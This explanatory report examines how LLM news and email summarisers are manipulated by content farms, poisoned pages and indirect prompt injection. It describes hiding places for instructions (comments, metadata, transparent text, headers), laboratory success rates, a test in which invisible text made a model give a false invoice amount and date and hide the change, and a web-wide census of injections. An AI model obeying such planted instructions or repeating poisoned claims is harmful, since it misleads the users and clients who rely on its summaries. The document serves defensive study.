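# Injection and manipulation risks in automated news aggregation and summarization

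## What is an automated news pipeline, and where can an outsider write into it?

An automated news pipeline is a chain of software that collects news items, selects and cleans them, and passes them to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. The LLM summarises the items or uses them to answer questions. Search engines, AI companies, news organisations, banks and public relations firms run such pipelines, as do individual programmers with a script and a list of websites. Much of the material comes from the open web, where anyone can publish.

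### The products and their audience

The most widely seen product is the AI summary that a search engine places above its ordinary results. Google's version is called AI Overviews, and a related feature, AI Mode, turns the search page into a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can search the web and write an answer from the pages they find. Research agents take one request, run many searches, open the pages and write a report. Some run unattended. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), announced "information agents" that search around the clock for whatever the user wants to follow. News apps and publishers' own sites put bullet-point summaries above articles. An LLM can also condense text from several outlets into feeds, newsletters and phone alerts.

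Relatively few people deliberately use these products for news. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% never did, and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. International figures are similar. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7%, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The same institute's survey found that 54% used social media and video networks for news and 52% used television, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

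Far more people come across machine-written answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see AI summaries at least sometimes, and the share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in a search engine during the previous week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news.

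The search figures don't show how many people get news from AI search summaries, because they cover summaries on any subject and Google disables AI Overviews for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories. But *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten US adults use search to get news at least sometimes, and many of them are following up a story or checking whether it is true. Someone who searches for a rumour may well get a machine-written answer first.

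The companies' own numbers are larger but less specific to news. Pichai said in May 2026 that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion. The Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). OpenAI claims that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users and receives about one search-like query for every five of Google's, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the company has not explained the comparison. OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, notes that traffic data give a different result.

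### From source list to alert

In an invented example, someone wants to hurt Tarnbrook Valves, a manufacturer with sixty employees, and publishes a false but competently written report that it has filed for insolvency. The report appears on a site that looks like a regional business paper. A credit insurer runs a pipeline that sends its clients alerts about the firms they trade with.

**Source list.** The insurer's engineers first decide where news may come from. A closed list of forty news agencies and trade papers would keep out the Tarnbrook story, but it would also miss most true news about a sixty-person firm. Builders therefore tend to add local sites, forums, press-release services and aggregators, which republish, link to or rank news produced by others. Some skip the list and take whatever a search engine returns. Both approaches give outsiders a way in. They can post on a forum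 already on the list, or place the story in a content farm (a site or network that publishes many cheap articles for traffic, advertising income or influence) and wait for an aggregator to pick it up. In this example, an aggregator on the insurer's list picks up the fake paper.

**Crawl or feed.** Software then collects the items. A crawler fetches pages by following links, while a feed is a file in which a publisher lists new items with their headlines, times and web addresses. The software has to work out which items are new and which are duplicates, largely from the headline, byline and stated publication time, all of which the publisher writes. The age of the web domain is harder to fake. If a "regional paper" has a domain that was registered three weeks ago, that is a good reason to hold the item for human review.

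The **index** is the database that later stages search by words or meaning. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete experimental pipeline over 171,003 web pages. For each page, they stored five fields, all written by the page's owner: the title, the short description meant for search results, the headings, the machine-readable markup describing what the page is about, and the body text.

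Many pipelines use a search index that another company runs. Microsoft's Copilot draws on Bing, and ChatGPT's search probably relies largely on Bing alongside OpenAI's own index, according to a report by The Verge that the Chinese portal 凤凰网 relayed in *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026). Every product that depends on Bing's index benefits if Bing's staff or filters remove the Tarnbrook page as spam, and is exposed to the page if they miss it.

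**Retrieval and ranking.** Retrieval is the step that searches the index and picks the passages for the model. Engineers use the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for a system that joins this step to an LLM, so that the model can answer from passages fetched for the occasion as well as from what it absorbed in training. Kim and colleagues write the whole process as one expression:

*A* = *G*(*q*, *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*)))

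The retriever *R* takes a question *q* and a collection of documents *D* and returns a fixed number of candidates. The reranker *F* sorts them by relevance. The generator *G*, the LLM, writes the answer *A* from the question and the top-ranked passages, so a page that *R* leaves out cannot affect *A*.

Their retriever ranks passages separately on each field, then adds up the fractions 1/(κ + rank) for each passage, where κ is a constant. In a simplified example with κ = 60 and only two fields, a passage that ranks first on its title and 300th on its body text scores 1/61 + 1/360, or about 0.019. A passage that ranks 50th on both scores 2/110, or about 0.018, so it ranks lower overall. A headline written to match the question can therefore lift a page whose text is a poor match. A second model, the reranker, then processes the question and each passage together and scores how well they fit.

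Neither calculation measures whether the passage is true. Commercial engines add signals about a site's reputation, but these help least when few pages cover the topic. A search for "Tarnbrook Valves insolvency" returns the false report, whose headline contains every word of the query, and perhaps a product catalogue. Researchers use the term "data void" for topics like this, which have so little reliable material that poor sources dominate the results.

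The attacker needs exposure, which means the pipeline retrieves the planted text and shows it to the model. Attackers can't count on this. The LLM often writes the search query itself, so they have to guess the wording, and Kim and colleagues found that rewriting a page's body text to suit the generator tended to make the page drop out of the retrieval results. The insurer also has a simple defence at this point for this particular story. Insolvencies normally leave a trace in a public register, so requiring a matching entry before any insolvency item goes further would block the story.

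**Text extraction.** An extraction program has to separate the article from the menus, advertisements, code and reader comments around it on a web page. Many systems do this before indexing, but a chatbot that opens a page live does it at this point. The program works from the page's code, so it may keep text that a human visitor never sees, or mistake a stranger's comment for part of the article. Careful extraction can remove both, but it can't remove the falsehood in the Tarnbrook report, which is in the visible text of the first paragraph.

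The **context** is all the text an LLM receives at one time: the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages. The software sets how many passages are included, their order, and whether each is labeled with its source and date. An outsider whose page is among those passages has written part of the model's input. If the page is labeled only "source 3", the model has no basis for distinguishing a three-week-old website from a news agency. Adding the domain, its age and the number of other outlets carrying the story would give the model information it could use to treat a suspect source cautiously, though whether it does so would have to be tested.

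In the summary step, the model writes a sentence such as "Tarnbrook Valves has filed for insolvency," and it may or may not name the source. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes how the LLM stands between the user and the search results, which shifts the job of judging whether a source is relevant and trustworthy from the person to the software. It also compares the process to the children's game of telephone, since a summary can depart from its sources in small ways that are hard to spot. For example, a report that the firm "may" file for insolvency could become a report that it has.

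Mitra and colleagues doubted that users would diligently follow the links to check, and the Reuters Institute's survey gives them some support. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from AI to the original source. That is fewer than half of the users, and people may well overstate how often they click through. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is, which leaves the checking to the same kind of system. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. But readers can only notice errors about things they already know, and hardly anyone knows the finances of Tarnbrook Valves. An editor who phoned the company would stop the story here, as would a rule against stating a damaging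 fact based on only one source.

**Republication.** The insurer sends the alert to clients and also posts it on its public news page, where another company's crawler collects it. Two sites now report the insolvency, one of them run by a respectable insurer, so a pipeline that counts pages will treat the story as confirmed without any further action by the attacker. To prevent this, the insurer can label its summaries as machine-written and include the address of the original report, so that other pipelines can count original reports instead of copies. Alerts already sent to clients are harder to correct, because clients may not read a correction.

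### Instructions and false statements

The Tarnbrook report is an example of content poisoning, which means placing false or promotional statements, with no instructions to the model, where a system will retrieve them or train on them. The report was simply false, and it would have misled a hurried human just as well.

The attacker could have added a passage, perhaps invisible on screen, instructing any LLM that might process the page to include or omit certain things in its summary. This is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an LLM will later read, so that it may follow them as if they came from its user. It can work because the model receives instructions and retrieved pages as one run of text. Mitra and colleagues describe such attacks as blurring the line between instructions and data. They list cheap LLM-written content farms, which aim to manipulate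 search rankings, as a separate means of attack.

"Planted text" means any text put online to change what an automated system says. It covers both injection and poisoning, and one page can contain both, but they call for different defences. Injection succeeds when the model departs from its task, so a developer can in principle train the model to ignore orders found in retrieved pages, or build software that strips them out. In poisoning, the model correctly summarises a page that is false, so a model wholly immune to injection would still have announced the insolvency of Tarnbrook Valves. Preventing that takes some judgement about sources or some evidence from outside the page, and both are harder to get for a small firm than for a large one.

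### Text read at answering time and text absorbed in training

Planted text can also reach a model through its training data. To train an LLM, developers gather huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. This makes the model more likely to produce some statements than others, but it doesn't store the pages as files that someone could look up. When the model answers from training alone, readers have no retrieved passage to check. Mitra and colleagues expect the telephone effect to be stronger in that case than when the model is given the source text.

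News can reach a model's answers far faster through retrieval than through training. A page can enter an answer as soon as an index has picked it up, whereas training data end before the model's release, and later information can reach the model only through its context. If the fake business paper goes offline, search engines will eventually drop the page and new answers will no longer draw on it, unless copies such as the insurer's survive. But a model trained on the report keeps whatever it learned until its developer retrains or replaces it.

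## How do content farms and aggregators get into the feeds that machines read?

Content farms are older than LLMs. Around 2010, companies such as Demand Media, the owner of eHow, studied what people typed into search engines and paid freelancers small sums to write a page for each query. Other operators replaced writers with "article spinners", programs that turned one text into many by swapping in synonyms. Scientific American describes the result as novel-seeming prose with nothing new in it. Farms also linked their sites to one another, because search engines treat links as a sign of reputation. An essay in Communications of the ACM, written when ChatGPT was new, warned that LLMs could industrialise work that had required human labour.

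In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 49 sites in seven languages that followed the old content-farm business model with AI in place of writers (iTnews, *AI powering clickbait news sites*, 2023). Some published hundreds of articles a day. An LLM can also rephrase a reporter's story so thoroughly that a simple comparison of wording misses the copy. Much of what a modern farm publishes is therefore roughly true, which makes its false stories harder to spot.

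Not every operator sets out to deceive. Nota News ran 11 sites with daily coverage of local government, schools and sports, and promised in a press release quoted by Poynter that an editorial team would oversee the LLM. The network closed in April 2026, after questions about copied stories on its site for Henrico County, Virginia, grew into a wider scandal (Axios, *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found*, 2026).

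### Counting the sites

For its first count, NewsGuard searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, then used text classification to confirm that AI had written most of the site, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. This search misses sites whose operators remove such phrases, including chatbot error messages, from their articles. NewsGuard now uses detection software from Pangram Labs, and its analysts check the results for false positives. With this method, NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 sites by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month.

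In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues count a site if it meets four conditions: AI produces a substantial part of its content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, an average reader would assume that people wrote the content, and there is strong evidence that the articles are published without significant human oversight. NewsGuard sells this data to advertisers and AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

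Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had found 15,000 fake AI news sites in French by July 2026, plus about 1,500 in English and smaller numbers in other languages. The same article gives NewsGuard a much smaller total of 3,749 across 16 languages, including French. Manach started with about 75 sites in May 2024 and had more than 4,000 by July 2025, according to Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*. Some of that growth must come from better searching, since students and fact-checkers began helping him.

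Manach relies mostly on metadata: how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether that author exists, who owns the domain, and which other sites share the site's advertising account. Manach doesn't use AI detectors, judging that they produce too many false positives and false negatives.

The two counts differ so much partly because Manach includes whole link farms, which are groups of sites that exist largely to link to one another. Fewer than 300 operators launched more than three-quarters of the sites, an average of at least 37 each. The number of sites is therefore a poor guide to the number of people running them, and it doesn't show how many people read them. In France, the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie found that the 250 AI-generated sites recommended most often had 15 to 16 million visitors in December 2025, and Manach puts the figure for April 2026 at 23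 million.

### Search indexes and recommendation feeds

Anyone can try to get pages into a search index without permission. The best-documented case is National Today, a site run by a public relations firm. In spring 2026, one directory of the site had more than 850,000 pages of machine-written local news in Google's index, according to GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow*, a case study by search consultant Glenn Gabe. The pages ranked in Google News and among the Top Stories in search results.

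Reporters at the technology magazine Futurism tried to count the articles the section published in one day and lost count at around 300. They found stories taken from large and small newsrooms, rewritten and published under invented bylines (Bernstein, 2026, *An AI 'News' Site Published 850,000 Fake Local Stories. Then It Vanished*). Dave's Computer Tips lists some of the publication names the stories ran under, such as Sacramento Today and Cleveland Today.

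After Futurism published its findings, Google removed the directory from its index. Gabe then repeated searches and prompts that had previously cited it. The pages had disappeared from AI Overviews and AI Mode, as expected, since both use Google's index. They had also disappeared from almost all the ChatGPT answers that Gabe rechecked. Gabe attributes this to ChatGPT drawing partly on Google's results, and suggests that the few remaining citations may come from Bing. This is plausible, but Gabe spot-checked a modest number of prompts, and OpenAI could have reacted to the same bad publicity.

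Recommendation feeds work without a query. Google Discover shows articles to people on Android phones and in Google's apps, based on their searches and other activity. To get into Discover, an operator needs to write a headline that many people will tap, but doesn't have to guess what they will search for. In October 2025, invented stories about British pensions and driving licences were among the feed's top performers. Waugh (2025), in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*, gives an estimate of 41 million views for one about supposed new rules for drivers over 62. That number comes from outside tracking tools, which have trouble with a personalised feed, and it would be more than half the UK's population if each view were a different person. Even a tenth of it would be a large audience for a site with no history. Waugh also found the same false information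 in AI Overviews.

Search Engine Land's *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem* reported that Google first replied that its systems keep out the vast majority of such content, and then said it was working on a fix for this type of spam. In February, Google (2026) described an update that aimed to reduce clickbait and show more original and locally relevant articles.

Before that update, by Manach's count, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most in summer 2025 were AI-generated, as were a third of the 120 technology news sites that Google News recommended most. Manach thinks this is partly because of how Discover measures interest. On one deceptive site, people stayed longer because they were scrutinising the article and writing complaints, and the system treated the extra time as a reason to recommend it more. Fraudsters also use Discover. PYMNTS's *AI Fake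 News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes an operation called Pushpaganda, which placed AI-written articles in the feed to trick readers into switching on browser notifications, then used the notifications to send them scareware.

Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, reported in June that Google had begun sporadically replacing publishers' links in the Discover feed with AI-written posts that summarise related stories. A fake article that once reached only the people who tapped on it could now become source material for a summary under Google's name.

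### Partnerships, press releases and RSS

In a syndication partnership, a portal licenses a publisher's articles and republishes them. The portal can vet the publisher once and then take everything it sends. Microsoft's MSN portal had such an agreement with BNN Breaking, a Hong Kong-based site that claimed to employ seasoned journalists around the world. A BNN employee told The New York Times in 2024 that the site had used a chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's article about an Irish broadcaster facing trial over alleged sexual misconduct. BNN added a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known broadcaster who had nothing to do with the case.

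MSN promoted the story, and for hours it was on the default home page of everyone in Ireland who used Microsoft's Edge browser, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Rise and Fall of BNN Breaking, an AI-Generated News Outlet*. Fanning sued both companies for defamation. Microsoft told the paper's reporters, Hill and Hsu, that it had ended the licence.

BNN had acquired other signs of credibility by then. beSpacific's *It Looked Like a Reliable News Site* notes that The Washington Post, Politico and The Guardian had all linked to its stories, and links from papers like these count in a site's favor in ranking systems. Yet an analyst quoted in Pixel Envy's *BNN Breaking Was an A.I. Sham* had reported in January 2023 that much of BNN's coverage was lightly reworded from mainstream sites, and had published a simple way to detect this. BNN went dormant fifteen months after that report.

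The news app NewsBreak carries licensed articles from Reuters, Fox, AP and CNN in the same feed as unlicensed local news and press releases that it collects from the web and rewrites with AI. On Christmas Eve 2023 it reported a shooting in Bridgeton, New Jersey, which it called a "Christmas Day tragedy". *Top news app in US has Chinese origins*, a Reuters investigation (Pearson, 2024), established that no such shooting took place. The town's police said the same in a Facebook statement, reproduced in *Reuters exposes NewsBreak's Chinese ties and AI-based local news hallucinations* (Kennedy). Using court documents, emails and a company memo, Reuters counted at least 40 instances since 2021 in which the app's AI tools led to erroneous stories, fictitious bylines or copied work. A pipeline that lists NewsBreak as one source takes in this material along with genuine agency copy.

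Paid press-release wires send text written by their clients to newsrooms, websites and databases. On April 22, 2026, a public relations agency, AMPLIFY (2026), used the wire GlobeNewswire to announce its alarm at Futurism's findings about National Today. A marketing-technology site reprinted the release verbatim. A third site carried the opening a day later, with a note crediting the update to "RSS Ingestion", so probably nobody there read it first. There is no sign that anything in the release was false, and the case shows how a release gets into feeds rather than an attack. But all three pages repeat one investigation by Futurism, to which the agency added only its name and opinion.

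RSS, the format behind that note, is a common feed standard, and an entry can hold an article's full text as well as its headline. A builder usually approves a feed's address once, and after that the publisher, or anyone who breaks into the publisher's system, controls what arrives. *Prompt injection via RSS* (2026), an unsigned essay, considers this risk for security teams that use an LLM to summarize technical warnings. It argues that instructions in a feed entry could make the model omit a genuine warning, and that an analyst who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect the omission. The essay cites no recorded incident.

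### Old names under new owners

When a publication closes and its owner stops paying for the domain, anyone can register the address. Thousands of old links from other sites still point there, and ranking systems may still count them in the new owner's favour. Kate Knibbs, a writer at WIRED, found that The Hairpin, a blog that had shut down, was full of AI-generated articles. She then identified an entrepreneur in Serbia who operated more than 2,000 such sites, including the former addresses of Apple Daily, the Hong Kong newspaper that closed in 2021, and an official Vatican website, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*.

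A domain-age check would have flagged the fake regional paper in the Tarnbrook example, but it fails here because the domain really is old. A closed list of trusted sources can fail the same way if nobody removes a newspaper that has gone out of business. Some search specialists suspect that expired domains also explain how spam sites got into Discover so fast, but Search Engine Land presents this only as a theory.

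An operator that buys a publication still in business gets its readers as well as its links. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigates Brown Brothers Media, which bought established titles on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 the company boasted of more than 50 million page views a month across its sites, a figure that outsiders can't easily verify. It began deleting content when the reporters asked questions. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company stopped publishing, at least for the time being, two weeks after the first article.

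### One story on many pages

Copies of a news story can appear within minutes. Indicator found that an AI-generated podcast had an episode about a pole vaulter on Spotify 17 minutes after a student newspaper at Duke University published a profile of the athlete. The podcast had no connection to the paper, but the episode contained nearly all the same facts and several of the same phrases. Recorded Future (2024) observed that CopyCop, a covert political influence network, altered articles from real outlets and republished them within 24 hours under more than 1,000 fake journalists' names.

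One owner can also appear to be many separate sources. NextDraft's *Local Rag Gag* relays an investigation of Good Daily, a set of AI-generated newsletters for 355 American towns and cities, all run by one person. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) traced a network of Facebook pages, operated largely from Vietnam, that recycled the same fabricated stories and published 355,296 posts from the start of 2025. Real outlets sometimes repeat false stories too. Waugh mentions one in France, that cars over ten years old would need an annual inspection, which human journalists picked up from AI-generated sites.

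This is a problem for any summariser that treats agreement between sources as a sign of truth. Suppose the fake regional paper reports that Tarnbrook Valves is insolvent, and five other sites copy the story. Two reporters investigate independently. One phones the company's suppliers, the other checks the insolvency register, and both write that Tarnbrook is trading normally. A pipeline retrieves all eight pages and tells the LLM to state what most sources agree on. Six of them carry the insolvency story, so the summary wrongly states that the firm is insolvent.

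The error looks worse in terms of probability. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and any outlet doing its own reporting gets such a question right 80% of the time, which is generous to the fake paper. Each independent report multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the software treats all eight pages as independent, the odds of insolvency are 4⁶/4², or 256 to 1. If it counts the false story and its copies as one report, the odds are 4/4², or 1 to 4.

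| Copies the software removes | Pages for insolvency | Pages against | Calculated probability of insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 99.6% |
| Three | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| Four | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| All five | 1 | 2 | 20% |

Removing most of the copies isn't enough, because a filter that catches three but misses two paraphrases still leaves three false pages against two accurate reports. Manach found that content farms deliberately reword articles to avoid accusations of duplicate content, and has seen one byline publish 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same story. Copies can also crowd out accurate reports earlier, at retrieval. If the pipeline passes only five passages to the model, the six false pages could fill all five places.

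If software counts only origins, a news agency report printed by hundreds of newspapers gets no more weight than a post on an unknown site. The builder would also need some measure of reliability. By the same arithmetic, a report from an agency that is right 98% of the time multiplies the odds by 49, while two of the 80% reports together multiply them by 16.

### How often AI answers cite these sites

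In the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. In 19 responses, about half the total, the chatbot cited at least one article from a network of sites that pose as local news and promote Democratic candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann, and its source code labelled them as news articles, which the owner of any page can do. NPR could not find out who runs the network.

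The figure of half can't be applied to news questions in general, because NPR asked about the kind of race that the network targets, and there may be few other pages that set out a House candidate's position on affordability. It also doesn't hold for every product. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), NPR's report, found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. Exposure to the same pages evidently depends a good deal on how a company filters and ranks them.

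Gabe documented ChatGPT citing National Today, and Waugh found fake pension and licence news in AI Overviews, but neither measured how often this happened across a representative set of questions. Bernstein also reports Gabe's November 2026 finding that Google had indexed more than six million pages from Facebook Answers, a directory of AI-generated summaries of public Facebook posts. These pages ranked for millions of queries across ordinary results, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. A list of known content farms would probably not include them because they come from a large platform.

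To estimate how often AI answers cite content farms overall, researchers would need a random sample of the news questions people ask, the sources cited in each answer, and a judgement on whether each source is a content farm. Google and OpenAI have the questions. Even with this data, citations would measure influence imperfectly, since a model may cite a farm for a harmless detail, or take a claim from one page and cite another that repeats it.

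## How does an instruction hidden in a page change a summary, and how common is it?

A hidden instruction changes the summariser's task, whereas a false report, such as the one about Tarnbrook Valves, gives it false material to summarise. Suppose Tarnbrook, still solvent, publishes a web page with its half-year results and, lower down, a recall of 4,000 faulty valves. An employee adds an instruction to the page's code for any AI system to leave the recall out of its summary. Everything visible on the page is true, but clients who read only the credit insurer's alert learn about the results and not the recall.

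*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues tested systems including Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected its answers even when a human visitor couldn't see them. They also found that a model might run further searches to support the injected claim, or show only some of its sources. They warned of summaries that misrepresent a document, hide a particular source or contain undisclosed advertising.

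### Commands and content in one stream

An LLM receives the operator's instructions and the page as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next given everything before it, adds that token, and repeats. Training has made the model likely to follow a request in the sequence with text that fulfils it. A command in the middle of a news article can have the same effect as one from the operator because the model processes both in the same way.

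The software usually puts markers around the page to show where it begins and ends. But the markers are tokens too, and they only make some continuations more likely than others. Developers also train models to favour the operator's instructions, which makes a successful injection less likely but still possible. David C, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current LLMs "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt.

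*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this with an old weakness of the telephone network. The network once carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s, telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately.

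LLMs have no separate channels for instructions and data, and a summariser would be of little use if the page's words couldn't affect its output. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes David C's view that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection has been. Google's security engineers seem to agree. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't a problem one solves once and moves on from.

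### Which hidden text reaches the model

A web page is a file of text and markup, and a browser displays only part of it. Programmers leave comments in the markup for one another. Metadata near the top of the file describes the page to search engines and social networks. Images carry "alt text", a description for people who use screen readers. Styling rules can keep a paragraph off the screen, shrink it to nothing, make it transparent or color it white on a white background. These features all have legitimate uses, but any of them can be used to hide an instruction. The web server also sends headers, which are short lines of technical information that arrive before the page.

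How the pipeline converts the page determines whether any of this reaches the model. The table shows what common tools do, although individual programs differ.

| Where the instruction is | Raw HTML | Text with the markup stripped out | Text exported by a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the code | Included | Dropped | Dropped |
| Metadata or alt text | Included | Usually dropped | Usually dropped |
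| Paragraph that the styling keeps off the screen | Included | Included | Usually dropped |
| Transparent, tiny or white-on-white text | Included | Included | Usually included |
| Server header | Only if the software adds it | Dropped | Dropped |

If Tarnbrook's employee put the line in an HTML comment, an insurer whose program strips out markup would never pass it to the model. If the line is in transparent type, the same program keeps the text but discards the styling rule, so nothing in the model's input shows that a human visitor couldn't see the line. Using raw HTML preserves the styling rule, but it also passes the model any text hidden elsewhere in the page, including in comments, and makes the input much longer.

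Some pipelines use a structured format that keeps headings, links and image descriptions, so alt text can get through. Others read metadata to find a story's headline, author and date. An RSS entry can contain an article's full HTML, including its comments and alt text.

The same mismatch occurs in PDFs. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a set of test files for hidden instructions, treats the problem as a difference between what people see and what extraction software passes on. It cites work on malicious fonts, which display one set of letters while the software extracts another. A filter that looks for white text or tiny type wouldn't detect this.

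### Laboratory tests

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 141 clean web pages in the style of blogs, news articles, product listings and other common types. They made a copy of each page and added an instruction in one of eight hiding places, chosen at random. An automated browser opened every page and extracted the full HTML and the visible text. They asked two models for a one-paragraph summary of each version, then read the summaries to see whether the instruction had worked.

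The hidden instructions worked on 41 of the 140 injected pages (29%) scored for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and on 22 (16%) for Google's smaller Gemma 9B. On one page of customer reviews, an instruction in the metadata made the model write its summary in the voice of a pirate.

| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 17 | 6 |
| Comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent text | 10 | 9 |
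| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |
| The other four | 0 | 0 |

The four hiding places with no successes were alt text, labels for screen readers, an encoded attribute and a paragraph that the styling kept off the screen. The last result is odd because transparent text worked. One possible reason is that a browser's text export usually omits such a paragraph but keeps transparent text, so the models may have received the transparent instruction twice, in the HTML and again in the exported text. But instructions in comments and metadata also worked, even though they appeared only in the HTML.

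Verma and Yadav also measured how similar the summaries of the clean and injected pages were, and found large differences. But an LLM may word two summaries of the same clean page quite differently, and the paper doesn't measure that variation. This makes the differences hard to interpret, so the hand count is better evidence.

The security company Forcepoint ran a smaller test in 2026, with a more worrying result. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes how Gibney connected Microsoft's Outlook to a simple summariser that used the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Gibney prepared two emails about an invoice that looked almost identical on screen, but one had 472 extra characters in invisible type, nearly half of what the model received. The hidden text contained a different amount and date, a claim that the visible message was an outdated draft, and a request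 that the model not mention any of this.

All ten summaries of the injected email gave the false date and the false amount, which was more than five times the real one. None of the ten summaries of the clean email did. No summary mixed the two versions or mentioned a contradiction, so the reader had no reason to open the original.

The score of ten out of ten comes from one email and one model. Gibney also set the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero. This makes repeated runs nearly identical, so the ten runs are closer to one result checked ten times than to ten separate results. The summariser had no protection, and Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The test proves that a summary's facts can be replaced completely without being noticed, but it can't show how often that would happen elsewhere.

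Commercial products have failed in similar ways. In July 2025 the security group 0din described an attack on email summaries in Google's Gemini (IT Brew, 2025). Invisible text in an email made Gemini add a false security warning to its summary, with a phone number for fake technical support.

### What crawls of the web have found

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports a search for such instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). It used 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variations on ignoring earlier instructions, and returned 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. After checking the matches, the researchers counted 12,075 genuine instructions on 9,676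 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

The researchers added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, bringing the collection to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. These additions don't help estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched the two services specifically for injections.

As with content farms, relatively few people seem to be responsible for a large number of pages. Just 54 wordings cover 95% of the collection. Almost all of the 542 instructions to include a citation come from one website. One wording appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the collection, and almost exactly as many hosts send one unusual type of header. This looks like one operator or one piece of shared software.

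About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display. Headers held 7,887, slightly more than half of all the instructions, and most news pipelines discard headers. Another 1,996 were in structured data, the markup that describes a page to search engines, and 675 were in comments. The rest were in the body of the page. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the body were gone, and styling hid 92% of the ones they could still check.

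In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 instructions, under 2%, were in comments or other user posts. This is reassuring for builders worried about strangers' comments under news articles, though Common Crawl contains little from the large social networks.

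The researchers also sorted the instructions by purpose. One instruction can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems reusing personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
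| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
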